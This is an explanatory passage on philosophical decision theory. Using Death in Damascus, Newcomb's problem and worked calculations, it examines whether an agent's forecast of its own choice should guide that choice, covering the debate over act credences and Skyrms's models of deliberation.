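# Whether an agent should act on its first forecast of its own choice

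## What does it mean for an agent to act on a forecast of its own choice?

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, a firm, a machine) should choose, given what it believes and wants. Most of the theory assumes that these beliefs are settled before the agent starts to choose. But an agent about to choose usually has some expectation of what it will do, and sometimes that expectation is itself evidence about which option would turn out best. Thinking the problem through then changes the expectation, which changes the evidence, so it is no longer obvious which set of beliefs the agent should act on. Philosophers have argued about such cases since the late 1970s, mostly using an old story about a man who tries to run away from Death.

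### Death in Damascus

A man in Damascus meets Death, who looks surprised and then tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." Terrified, the man buys a camel that night and rides to Aleppo. The next day Death knocks on the door of the room where he is hiding. The man says he thought Death would be looking for him in Damascus. Death replies that he was surprised to see the man there because their appointment was in Aleppo.

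Armendt (2019) notes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that versions of the story go back at least to the ninth century. Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought it into decision theory in 1978, with some additions. Death works from an appointment book, and a person dies if and only if the book lists the right city for the right time. The entries are made weeks ahead, based on highly reliable predictions of where people will be. The man knows all this. Nothing he does now can change his entry, but where he goes is a very good clue to which city it lists.

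Say he thinks he will probably flee to Aleppo. Then his entry probably reads Aleppo, and he would be safer staying put. So he leans towards staying. But now he expects to be in Damascus tomorrow, so the entry probably reads Damascus, so Aleppo looks safer after all, and round he goes. (Nobody has brought him any news in the meantime. All he has learned is which way he himself was leaning.)

### Beliefs, values and states

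Decision theorists measure how strongly an agent believes something by a probability between 0 and 1, called a *credence*. An *act credence* is an agent's credence that it will take an option it is considering. An agent's *first forecast* is the set of act credences it has before it deliberates. Some philosophers deny that a deliberating agent can have act credences, but the example of the man going back and forth requires that it can.

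An outcome's *utility* is a number representing how good the agent considers it. An option's *expected utility* is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The difficulty is deciding which probabilities to use.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether or not they will pass the exam, so they may as well not study. The mistake is to treat passing as already settled, when studying makes it more likely. To block this sort of reasoning, causal decision theorists reserve the word *state* for a way the world might be that the agent cannot influence and that fixes what each option would bring about. "I will pass" does not describe a state in this sense, because the student can influence whether they pass. The philosopher David Lewis called such states dependency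 hypotheses, because each one fully specifies how what the agent cares about depends on what the agent does. "The entry reads Aleppo" qualifies because the man cannot change the entry, and together with his choice of city it settles whether he lives.

With states in hand there are two ways to average. Write u(A, K) for the utility of what option A would bring about in state K. The *causal expected utility* of A weights each state by the agent's present credence in it:

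U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A, K)

The sum runs over all the states. The *evidential expected utility* of A weights each state by its probability on the supposition that the agent takes A:

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) · u(A, K)

Causal decision theory is the view that a rational agent picks an option with the highest U, and evidential decision theory is the view that a rational agent picks an option with the highest V.

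One attraction of the evidential formula is that it handles the student's case directly, without our first having to find the right states. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* supposes that the student is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. It sets the utilities at 1 for passing after study, −8 for failing after study, 5 for passing without study and −2 for failing without it. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has one of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. A causal decision theorist agrees, since studying is a sign of passing because it helps her pass. The two theories can give different recommendations when an option is a sign of something it does nothing to cause.

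### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds a thousand dollars and an opaque one that holds either a million dollars or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. Earlier, a predictor forecast this choice and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was that the agent would take that box alone. The agent knows the rules and knows that the predictor is good at forecasting such choices, but cannot see inside the opaque box.

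| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Let utility equal dollars, and let the predictor be right nine times in ten whichever way the agent chooses. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, works through the evidential formula with these figures. On the supposition that the agent takes only the opaque box, the million is there with probability 0.9, so

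V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000.

On the supposition that the agent takes both, the million is there with probability 0.1, so

V(both) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000.

Taking one box wins by a wide margin.

The causal formula needs a different number, the agent's present credence that the million is in the box, with no supposition about the choice. Say it is 0.5. Then

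U(one box) = 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000,

U(both) = 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000.

Taking both wins, by exactly the thousand dollars in plain view.

Philosophers have never agreed on who is right. One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Two-boxers answer that the contents are already settled. The textbook chapter describes a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one is empty or full, so the agent can know the advice without hearing it. Two-boxers also reply that the rich one-boxers were choosing between a million and slightly more than a million, and took the smaller amount.

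The same structure arises without an uncanny predictor when two prisoners think alike. In the chapter's version, each can confess or stay silent. Confessing shortens a prisoner's sentence whatever the other does, from one year to none if the other stays silent and from eight years to five if the other confesses. But if each is 80% confident that the other will choose as they do, one prisoner's silence is evidence that the other will stay silent too. Counting each year as −1, the evidential formula gives −2.4 for silence and −4 for confession. Confession scores higher on the causal formula, because one prisoner's silence does nothing to cause the other's.

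### How a forecast gets into the causal formula

The causal formula has no term for the agent's act credences. It has credences in states and utilities of outcomes, and that is all. It would be natural to conclude that a causal decision theorist can ignore the agent's own forecast. That conclusion is wrong, and the reason is a piece of elementary probability. The credence in a state is itself an average over the things the agent might do:

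P(K) = P(K | A) · P(A) + P(K | B) · P(B)

for an agent with two options, A and B. The act credences P(A) and P(B) are sitting inside P(K). An agent who comes to think A more likely, and who takes A as a sign of K, has to think K more likely too.

The 0.5 in the calculation above was therefore not a free choice. With a predictor who is right nine times in ten, it is the credence of someone who thinks themselves equally likely to take one box or both. An agent with a different forecast gets different numbers:

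| Credence in taking only one box | Credence that the million is there | U(one box) | U(both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 180,000 | 181,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 820,000 | 821,000 |

Huttegger describes what follows as a feedback loop. The agent's credences about its acts affect its credences about states, which affect the acts' expected utilities. Those expected utilities are evidence about what the agent will do, at least if it expects to choose by them, so its credences about its acts change again. How much they change each time depends on the agent's rule for revising them.

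In Newcomb's problem, the loop doesn't change which option is better. The values in the last two columns of the table change with the forecast, but they always differ by 1,000. Taking both boxes is better in each state, so it is better however the agent weights the states. (Decision theorists say that such an option *dominates* the other.) An agent who grows more confident of taking both boxes also grows more confident that the opaque box is empty, but this gives no reason to switch.

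Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, thinks this feature of the example has caused some misunderstanding. Causal decision theory was developed in response to Newcomb's problem, and people who think mainly about that problem can conclude that the theory forbids an agent to use information about its own inclinations. On Joyce's reading, the theory instead forbids the agent to credit an option with good things that the option indicates but does not cause. The agent should still use whatever its inclinations reveal about what its options would cause.

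### When the forecast changes the verdict

In the Damascus case, neither city is better in every state, so the man's forecast of his own choice matters a great deal. Suppose survival is worth 1 and death 0, and the book is right nine times in ten whichever city he ends up in. The causal expected utility of staying in Damascus is then his credence that the entry reads Aleppo, and that of fleeing is his credence that it reads Damascus. If he is 0.8 confident that he will flee, his credence that the entry reads Aleppo is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so staying is worth 0.74 and fleeing 0.26. If this leads him to become 0.8 confident that he will stay, the two values swap.

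Harper generalizes the case in *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice* (2022). Damascus has the higher causal utility whenever the man thinks he is more likely to choose Aleppo, and vice versa. The two tie only when he thinks them equally likely. With these numbers, the evidential formula doesn't vary with his forecast, because he has a one-in-ten chance of living supposing either that he stays or that he flees.

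The man faces *decision instability*, in which leaning towards any option makes another look better. This does not depend on the symmetry of the two cities. Suppose the ride lowers his utility by 0.1 whether he lives or dies. He is now indifferent when he is about 0.44 confident that he will flee, but if he is sure he will flee, he still does better to stay, and if he is sure he will stay, he still does better to flee. Decision instability can also arise without anything supernatural. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of matching pennies, a game in which two players each show a coin, one hoping that the sides match and the other that they don't. If both are good at reading each other, the player who wants a match and settles on heads has reason to expect the other to show tails, and so to switch.

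A related idea picks out what the man lacks. An option is *ratifiable* if it still looks best on the supposition that the agent has decided on it. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes the condition for causal decision theory as

U(A ‖ A) ≥ U(B ‖ A) for every alternative B,

where the double bar means that the agent works out the utilities as they would stand once it had irrevocably chosen A. Taking both boxes passes. Supposing that choice made, the million is there with probability 0.1, and both boxes are worth 101,000 against 100,000 for one. Taking one box fails, since an agent who had settled on it would value it at 900,000 and both boxes at 901,000. In Damascus everything fails. Had the man settled on Aleppo, Aleppo would be worth 0.1 to him and Damascus 0.9, and the same holds the other way round.

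The term comes from Richard Jeffrey, who introduced the idea as an amendment to evidential decision theory. Paul Weirich and Harper later combined it with the causal formula. In Jeffrey's version, the agent supposes that it has *decided* on the act, while in theirs it supposes that it *performs* the act. These suppositions can differ because people do not always carry out what they decide.

If the man lets a coin toss pick the city, and Death cannot foresee how it lands, he has an even chance of living. Deciding to toss gives him no reason to prefer either city outright, so tossing is ratifiable. But the story didn't offer this option, and Armendt warns against solving a decision problem by swapping it for a different one. It is also easy to remove the coin's advantage, for instance by having Death hunt down anyone who randomises. Joyce adds that in other unstable cases, resolving to randomise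 may leave the agent's credences in the states unchanged, and then choosing one of the options outright still looks better than the gamble.

### Three answers

Suppose the man choosing between the two cities starts out 0.8 confident that he will flee, and his forecast changes as he deliberates. One answer is that he should act on his first forecast, choosing whatever has the highest expected utility by the credences he held before he began to deliberate, which here means staying in Damascus. A second is that he should act on his current beliefs, so that the right choice is whichever looks best when he stops deliberating, whenever that is. The third is that he should act only at a *deliberational equilibrium*, a set of act credences and valuations that further deliberation leaves unchanged. In his case, that means waiting until the two cities look equally good.

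## Can an agent assign a probability to an act while deciding whether to do it?

All three answers assume that a man who is still deciding where to go can be 0.8 confident that he will flee. The pragmatist philosopher Isaac Levi thought that the man shouldn't have any such credence. Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), finds two claims in this slogan. The *weak thesis* is that an agent choosing among options doesn't give any of them a probability of 0 or 1. The *strong thesis* is that the agent doesn't give them any probability at all.

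The weak thesis is fairly easy to accept, since someone who is already certain of ordering the white wine seems to have finished choosing. It also allows the man in Damascus his forecast of 0.8, which is neither 0 nor 1, whereas the strong thesis would rule that forecast out.

The strong thesis applies only to the options an agent is choosing among now. Most of its defenders are happy for the agent to forecast what it will choose next week, and for onlookers to forecast what it will choose today. They also leave conditional probabilities alone, so the man may still be 0.9 confident that Death's book lists Aleppo supposing that he goes there. But the gap spreads. As Rabinowicz points out, if the probability of some event E depends on whether the agent does A, then

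P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not-A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not-A)].

Let A be fleeing to Aleppo and E be the book's listing Aleppo. The probability of E is 0.9 given A and 0.1 given not-A. If the man is 0.74 confident that the book lists Aleppo, his credence that he will flee there has to be (0.74 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.8. So anyone with a credence about the book also has one about his own choice. If the strong thesis is right, he can have neither credence, and then neither city has a causal expected utility.

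### Betting on one's own act

Many decision theorists, following Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, measure credences by bets. Suppose a bet costs 45 and pays 100 if it rains, and someone is equally willing to buy or sell it. Their *betting rate* for rain is 45/100, and on this approach their credence in rain is also 0.45. Only the ratio matters, so someone willing to pay 45 for a bet with a prize of 100 should also be willing to pay 9 for one with a prize of 20.

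In *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (1977), Spohn objected to decision theories that assign probabilities to acts, arguing in part that betting rates cannot measure an agent's credences in her own acts. Rabinowicz reconstructs the argument with numbers that fit the following case. A diner values white wine at 10 and red at 6. Someone offers her a bet on her ordering red, which costs 10 and pays 15. Taking the bet and ordering red would bring her 6 + 5 = 11, which beats the 10 from white, so she does both. If the bet instead costs 4 and pays 6, taking it and ordering red would bring her only 6 + 2 = 8, so she turns it down and orders white. The price is two thirds of the prize in both bets, but her choice depends on the difference between them. She therefore has no betting rate for ordering red, and if credences are betting rates, she has no credence in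 it.

The argument tacitly assumes that the diner is sure she will order red once she has bet on it. If she isn't sure, she might reasonably keep her 10. If she is sure because she knows she always does what is best, she can work out what she will do, which the weak thesis rules out. Rabinowicz repairs the argument by supposing only that she would *probably* order red after betting. The offer alone then makes red seem more likely to her, because she expects to take the bet and so have a new reason to order red. This means the bet changes the probability it was supposed to measure.

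In Levi's version, the bet and the wine form one decision with four options. Suppose the bet is now on white, and its price and prize are both 15.

| | Order white | Order red |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bet | 10 + 15 − 15 = 10 | 6 − 15 = −9 |
| Refuse the bet | 10 | 6 |

The diner loses nothing by taking the bet and ordering white, so she should be willing to pay any price up to the full prize. Her betting rate for white is therefore 1. If her credence equals her betting rate, she is certain that she will order white. Red is then no longer an option for her, according to the weak thesis.

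Levi objects to this result because the rules of rational choice are supposed to divide an agent's options into those it may take and those it may not. If an agent who assigns probabilities to its options is always certain that it won't take a bad one, and anything it is certain not to take isn't an option, the rules never exclude anything. Levi preferred to give up the assumption that agents assign probabilities to their options while deciding.

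### What the bets measure

Rabinowicz answers Levi with the example of a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle. The motorist is willing to change lanes, and he is willing to change lanes and accelerate. If he has any doubt about whether he'll change lanes when he accelerates, it doesn't follow that he is willing to accelerate. In the same way, the diner may be willing to bet on white *and* order it without being willing to pay 15 for the bet by itself, since she can't gain from it and might lose.

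Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replied that the doubt does not arise in this case. If ordering white while holding the bet is one of the diner's options, she must believe that she will do it if she chooses to. A diner who considers the bet by itself, wondering which wine will turn up, is no longer deciding which wine to order, and Levi readily accepted that she can then assign probabilities.

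This answer seems right about the four-option case, but it also shows that the betting rate has little to do with belief. The rate is 1 because white is better than red, and it would be 1 however much the diner wavered. Levi and his critics agree that the bet does not measure a degree of belief, but they disagree about whether the diner has one.

Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), thinks an agent can obviously have a credence even if betting on it would change it. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for doing so, he would still be awake at five in the morning. The bet would lower his credence, but he had one before anyone offered the bet. Joyce, in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), likewise blames the argument against credences about one's own acts on a flawed account of how to measure belief.

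Rabinowicz describes a betting arrangement that would, in principle, not change the diner's motives. She agrees to trade a bet on white at price C with prize S, without any idea whether the other party will make her buy it or sell it. If her credence in ordering white is p, buying is worth pS − C to her and selling is worth C − pS. One of these values is negative unless C = pS. If she judges such arrangements by the worse of the two values, she will accept only when C/S equals p, so her acceptance reveals her credence. Rabinowicz admits that people are almost never that ignorant of what the other party will require, and other rules for choosing under ignorance would give a different result. Still, the diner could have a credence in ordering white even if there is no convenient way to measure it.

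Hájek also doubts that assigning probabilities to one's own acts makes rules of rational choice pointless. Someone can be certain that she will choose rationally and still not know what she will choose, because she has yet to work out, by deliberating, which option is best. If Levi had in mind an ideal agent who sees the best option at once, that agent has no deliberating to do. A rational person also doesn't have to be certain that she is rational. And a diner who is sure that she won't order the red is still able to order it, which is all that most people mean by calling it an option.

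Levi replied in part that Rabinowicz had attacked the wrong claims. He thought even the weak thesis needed correcting, since the diner can be certain that she will order one wine or the other, and a probability of 0 doesn't always mean impossibility. For example, if a fair coin is tossed endlessly, the probability that the proportion of heads won't converge to one half is 0, but this could still happen. Levi required that each option remain a serious possibility for the agent.

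Levi's more important correction was that neither he nor Spohn had said it is incoherent to have credences about one's own options. An agent could have them, he wrote, but they would be "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, a by-product that plays no role in it. The proof that such credences lead to certainty assumed that they are betting rates and that they help determine the expected values of options. Levi conceded that he had never spelled out the first assumption in print, and did not blame Rabinowicz for missing it. Given this correction, the betting argument no longer shows that act credences can't exist, so the strong thesis now depends on the claim that they are useless.

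### Are act credences idle?

Spohn had argued for that claim separately, in a few lines that Hájek quotes. An agent chooses the act it likes most, "be its probability as it may," and how much it likes an act depends on what it believes would result and how much it likes those results. The act's probability plays no part in this, and neither the agent's choices nor its preferences would reveal it, so Spohn concludes that a model of decision should leave it out.

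It is strange to argue that an agent should give up a belief because decision theory doesn't use it. Savage's decision theory, the standard one among economists, doesn't use an agent's preferences about rain if she can't affect the weather, but people still have such preferences. Hájek takes this reply from Edward Elliott, and Rabinowicz makes a similar one. If the diner thought at lunchtime that she would probably have white, based on what she usually has, sitting down to choose gives her no evidence against that opinion. If the opinion does no harm, she seems to have no reason to drop it.

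Assigning a probability to an act while deciding whether to do it may even help the agent. Rabinowicz suggests that an agent can save effort by not thinking hard about an option that looks both unattractive and unlikely. He also points to Death in Damascus, where the man's changing forecast of his own choice explains why his preferences keep changing. Spohn replied in private correspondence that both suggestions treat decision theory as an account of the process of deliberating, and he thought it entirely inadequate for that purpose.

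That answer doesn't work for the Damascus case, because the forecast matters there even at a single moment. Which city looks safer under the causal formula depends on what the man now expects to do, however he came to expect it. Hájek makes the same point about every case in which an agent's acts are evidence about the states. Spohn's argument does better in Newcomb's problem, where the forecast never changes which option ranks higher.

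Joyce argues that act credences do nothing to justify a choice, but that an agent needs them to make one. To regard an act as under its control, an agent must be certain that it will do the act if it decides to. Joyce calls this condition Efficacy. Making a decision also consists partly in coming to believe that one has made it. While the diner compares the wines, her confidence that she will decide on white rises when white looks better and falls when red does. Given Efficacy, that confidence determines her credence that she will order white. Joyce concludes that deliberation requires prediction rather than crowding it out.

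On this view the diner changes her beliefs without learning anything about wine or her own habits, which looks like wishful thinking. Joyce, borrowing from the philosopher David Velleman, replies that beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling. If she becomes certain that she will decide on white, her certainty makes it true, so the belief provides its own evidence.

Efficacy alone can't support the conclusion. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, note that it concerns only what will happen if the agent decides one way or the other. Ramsey thought a person could have a definite view about that without having a view about how likely each decision is. Joyce also needs his claim that making up one's mind is a matter of forming beliefs, which someone who thinks intentions are not beliefs will reject.

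### The cost of a gap

Hájek raises many objections to what the strong thesis implies about the rest of an agent's beliefs. Suppose the diner thinks at lunch that she has an even chance of ordering red tonight. On the strong thesis, her credence disappears when she opens the menu at seven, and she has one again only after she has chosen. Standard Bayesian theory lets beliefs change only in response to evidence, and opening the menu gave her no evidence against anything. It also seems clear that she can compare how likely her options are. She is more likely to order red wine than to order red wine followed by port, and more likely to do either than to order a glass of petrol.

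The gap also affects propositions that nobody is deliberating about. Hájek imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq when his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. He can't have a credence that she will worry, since that would give him a credence about his choice. In another case, someone knows a great deal about an agent facing a decision and has forecast what the agent will do. She then discovers that she is the agent, and it would be odd if that discovery wiped out her forecast.

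Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, think that gaps like these are ordinary. (Hájek had renamed the thesis "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences", or DARC.) They describe a detective, Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. She learned something important at lunch and is still working out what it means. Reporting that she is 75% confident would be misleading, and nobody can yet say what her new credence is. Real thinkers take time to update their beliefs, so they are often between one credence and the next.

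This fairly answers the charge that credence gaps would wreck probability theory, but it doesn't establish that deliberation causes such a gap. Marple could no longer rely on her old credence because she had new evidence, while the diner with the menu may have no new evidence. Liu and Price acknowledge the difference and look for a further reason why choosing should displace a forecast.

### Transparency

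Their reason comes from the philosopher Richard Moran, who built on Roy Edgley's work. If someone asks what you believed yesterday about the weather, you search your memory. But if they ask whether you believe that it is raining now, you look out of the window instead of examining your mind. The question about your belief is *transparent* to a question about the world, meaning that you answer the first by answering the second.

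Moran says the same about action. A person can treat "What will I do?" as a theoretical question and answer it as they would for a stranger, by looking at past behaviour and present mood. Or they can treat it as a deliberative question and answer it by deciding what to do. Someone who answers it the second way does come to know what they will do, and can tell other people. But on Liu and Price's reading of Moran, a person who is deliberating is no longer treating the question as theoretical, and they think the claim that deliberation crowds out prediction is right about this.

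They illustrate this with a guest at a bed and breakfast. Each morning the owner asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. His forecasts keep turning out wrong. Eventually she asks, sarcastically, whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it today. For someone who is still deciding, the second question only repeats the first.

Liu and Price also use transparency to answer one of Hájek's best points. Hájek argued that an agent usually has better evidence about its choice than any onlooker, because it can feel which way it is leaning, so it would be odd if onlookers could have credences about the choice and the agent couldn't. Liu and Price agree that the agent has a special source of knowledge about its choice, which they identify as deliberation. But they say the agent can't deliberate while also treating itself as a stranger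 whose behaviour it is trying to predict.

This is a rather limited defence of the strong thesis. Liu and Price allow an agent to have credences about its act that come from tentative deliberation a moment earlier, and to keep a record of what it expected before it began deliberating. They also allow that a phone could go on calculating the probability that its owner will order toast, but they don't count the phone as part of the agent, since it isn't responsible for the decision. They exclude only a credence that the agent forms theoretically, from evidence, during deliberation. Katia Vavova complains in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) that Hájek never considered the most plausible version of the view he was attacking. Liu and Price's narrower claim is, at any rate, much harder to refute than the one he did attack.

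This view is harder to hold in the Damascus case than in the breakfast case. Suppose a friend who knows the man in Damascus well tells him that he is 80% likely to run. Someone deciding whether to eat toast could ignore that kind of remark, because it has no bearing on whether he would enjoy the toast. But the man can't ignore it, because it is evidence about what is written in Death's book. If he uses it to form a credence about the book, the formula at the start of this section implies a credence about his own choice.

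### Is the dispute about the word "credence"?

Liu and Price think the dispute over whether a deliberating agent has credences about its own acts is mostly verbal. Joyce counts a half-formed intention as a kind of partial belief, so he holds that the agent has such credences while it deliberates. Ramsey and Levi keep intentions separate from beliefs and hold that the agent has none until it has decided. All of them can agree that something in the agent's mind comes in degrees, concerns the act, and gets stronger or weaker as the agent thinks. Joyce also agrees with Levi that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is bad reasoning, and he calls act probabilities "a kind of epiphenomena", which is nearly Levi's phrase.

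Price had earlier suggested another compromise, in a 2015 talk that Hájek reports. He proposed that a deliberating agent has credences about its options, but that they are "muted" and don't guide its choice. Hájek welcomes this as a retreat, since a muted credence is still a credence. He adds that some theories of choice need credences about acts to "speak loudly".

That last remark identifies a substantive disagreement about whether the man may use his 0.8, whatever one calls it, to work out what Death's book probably says. Levi held that if an agent has such probabilities, they must not help determine the expected values of its options. Joyce came close to this in 2002, when he wrote that act probabilities are harmless as long as they stay out of the calculation of any act's expected utility. By 2009 he held that an agent should take account of information about what it is likely to do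 whenever that information bears on what its acts would cause. The two policies lead to the same choice in Newcomb's problem, but in Damascus only Joyce's 2009 policy gives the man a reason to prefer one city.

Levi accepted the large consequences of his view. Causal decision theory could not handle any case where acts are evidence about states. Neither could Richard Jeffrey's original evidential theory, which assigns probabilities to acts as well as to everything else. The surviving theory would use only the probabilities of outcomes given each option. It would value both cities at 0.1, and it would give no answer in some versions of Newcomb's problem. If the agent knows only how often people's choices match the predictor's forecasts, it needs a prior probability for the forecasts to work out the probability of a forecast given a choice, and that prior would also commit it to a probability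 for its own choice. Game theory would lose Robert Aumann's argument that rational players will reach a *correlated equilibrium*, in which their choices may depend on a shared signal, because the argument starts from probabilities that each player assigns to every combination of acts, including its own.

If the strong thesis is right, the man in Damascus has no first forecast to act on once he starts deliberating, no later forecast, and no equilibrium to wait for. On Liu and Price's narrower version, he still remembers what he used to expect and has whatever credences his latest inclinations give him.

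The case for the strong thesis looks weak. The betting argument shows only that bets fail to measure an agent's probability for his own act, and the idleness argument fails in the cases where the forecast makes a difference. Rabinowicz says, more cautiously, that his considerations together give good grounds for doubt. If the strong thesis is false, the man may start with his 0.8 and use it to work out which city looks safer, but this doesn't settle whether he should choose on that basis or keep thinking.

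## How do an agent's forecasts of its own choice change as it deliberates, and where do they settle?

If the man in Damascus keeps deliberating, his forecast might swing between the two cities forever, or it might settle. Which happens depends mostly on how far he shifts his credences each time one city looks safer than the other. The philosopher Brian Skyrms published a model of this process in 1982 and developed it in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). Armendt, Huttegger and Joyce all work with versions of it.

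### One round of deliberation

In each round of deliberation, the agent uses its credences about its own choice to update its credences about the states, and then uses those to calculate the expected utility of each option. It becomes more confident that it will take the options that look good and less confident that it will take the others. The next round starts from these revised credences.

To tell which options look good, the agent needs something to compare them with. Skyrms uses the *status quo*, which is the average of the options' expected utilities, weighted by the agent's act credences:

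SQ = Σ P(A) · U(A)

Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, suggests treating an agent's credences about its own acts as its best estimate of what it would do if it had to choose right now. On that reading, the status quo is what the agent can expect to get if somebody interrupts its deliberation.

A rule for revising act credences *seeks the good* if it raises an option's credence only when that option is worth more than the status quo, and raises the total credence of all such options when there are any. With two options, this means raising the credence of the one that currently looks better. These conditions don't fix the size of the change, so many rules meet them, and Skyrms concentrated on two.

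The *Nash map* comes from a construction that the mathematician John Nash used to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. An option's *covetability* is the amount by which it beats the status quo, or zero if it doesn't:

c(A) = max(U(A) − SQ, 0)

The agent's new credence in A is then

p′(A) = [k · p(A) + c(A)] / [k + Σ c(B)],

where the sum runs over all the options and k is a positive number, the *index of caution*. The larger k is, the less the agent moves in one round.

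The *Bayesian rule* is simpler:

p′(A) = p(A) · U(A) / SQ

If an option is worth a tenth more than the status quo, the agent's credence in it goes up by a tenth. The name refers to Bayes's theorem, which tells an agent with new evidence to multiply its credence in each act by the probability of that evidence given the act, and then to rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Here the new evidence is the outcome of the agent's own calculation. Pacuit (2012), in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, points out that the agent has no worked-out view of how probable that outcome was, so Skyrms has to assume that the probabilities rise with the options' expected utilities. If they are proportional to the expected utilities, the formula follows. (Skyrms also calls it the Darwin rule, after models of evolution in which strategies that do better than average become more common.)

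The Bayesian rule doesn't work with negative utilities, so Skyrms suggests rescaling them. We can do this by counting the worst outcome as zero. Where we set zero affects how fast the agent deliberates. Adding 10 to every utility would keep the options in the same order, but the ratio of each option's utility to the status quo's would be closer to 1, so the agent's forecast would change more slowly.

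The Nash map can move an agent away from an option it was sure of taking, whereas the Bayesian rule cannot, because it multiplies credences and so leaves credences of 0 and 1 unchanged. Skyrms counted this in the Bayesian rule's favour, since someone who is sure what he will do has no need to deliberate. Strictly speaking, though, it means that the rule seeks the good only when the agent gives every option some credence.

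### The man in Damascus, with numbers

Survival is worth 10 to the man and death 0, and staying in Damascus adds 1 whether he lives or dies, because it spares him the ride. These are the utilities from the earlier example in which the ride counts against leaving, multiplied by ten and shifted so that the worst outcome is 0.

| | Book lists Damascus | Book lists Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 1 | 11 |
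| Flee to Aleppo | 10 | 0 |

The book is right with probability 0.9 whichever city he ends up in. Write p for his credence that he will flee. His credence that the book lists Aleppo is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, and so

U(Aleppo) = 10 × (0.9 − 0.8p) = 9 − 8p,

U(Damascus) = 10 × (0.1 + 0.8p) + 1 = 2 + 8p.

Suppose he starts by thinking he will probably stay, with p = 0.2. Aleppo is then worth 7.4 and Damascus 3.6, so the status quo is worth 0.2 × 7.4 + 0.8 × 3.6 = 4.36. By the Bayesian rule, his credence in fleeing rises to 0.2 × 7.4 / 4.36, or about 0.34. When he repeats the calculation, Aleppo still looks better, but by less, because he is now more worried that Death expects him there. The next table shows four rounds for him and for a second man who starts at 0.8.

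| Round | Credence in fleeing, starting at 0.2 | Credence in fleeing, starting at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Both are heading for 0.4375, where 9 − 8p equals 2 + 8p and each city is worth 5.5. At that point neither city beats the status quo, so no rule that seeks the good would move them further. The credence is below one half because staying has an extra point in its favour. The two cities therefore balance only when the man is slightly more worried about Damascus than about Aleppo, as he is when he thinks he will probably stay.

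If the two men had acted on their first forecasts, they would have gone to different cities. At 0.2, Aleppo looks better by 7.4 to 3.6, and at 0.8, Damascus looks better by 8.4 to 2.6. The men have the same values and trust the book equally, so they differ only in their forecasts of their own choices. Several well-known cases have the same structure, including Andy Egan's Murder Lesion, in which someone's inclination to shoot is evidence that she would miss.

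### Why the forecast need not swing

The man goes round and round in the original story but not in the table, because his steps are smaller in the table. If he starts at 0.2 again and uses the Nash map with an index of caution of 1, Aleppo's covetability is 7.4 − 4.36 = 3.04, so his credence in fleeing becomes (0.2 + 3.04)/(1 + 3.04), or about 0.80. Damascus then looks much better, and his credence drops to 0.14. Over the next rounds it moves to 0.83, 0.13 and 0.83, and it keeps alternating between roughly those two values. With an index of caution of 10, it moves from 0.2 to 0.39, 0.42 and 0.43, and settles down.

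Skyrms also considered deliberation in continuous time, with no separate rounds. Stated for causal expected utility, what Huttegger calls Skyrms's law of motion requires the following:

- dp/dt is positive when U(Aleppo) > U(Damascus),
- dp/dt is negative when U(Aleppo) < U(Damascus),
- dp/dt is zero when the two are equal.

A credence that moves continuously from 0.2 toward 0.8 must reach 0.4375 on the way, and it stops there. Armendt notes that continuous deliberation always reaches equilibrium in Death in Damascus, and that it never shows the back-and-forth that the story describes. Deliberation in discrete rounds may swing back and forth, but the swings will die out if the agent makes smaller and smaller adjustments.

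Skyrms later proposed a rule that has this damping built in. Harper describes it as treating each round of deliberation as if it were a trial in an experiment. The agent finds the best-looking option and counts it as having occurred once. After N rounds, an option that has come out best n times gets the credence

(n + 1) / (N + m),

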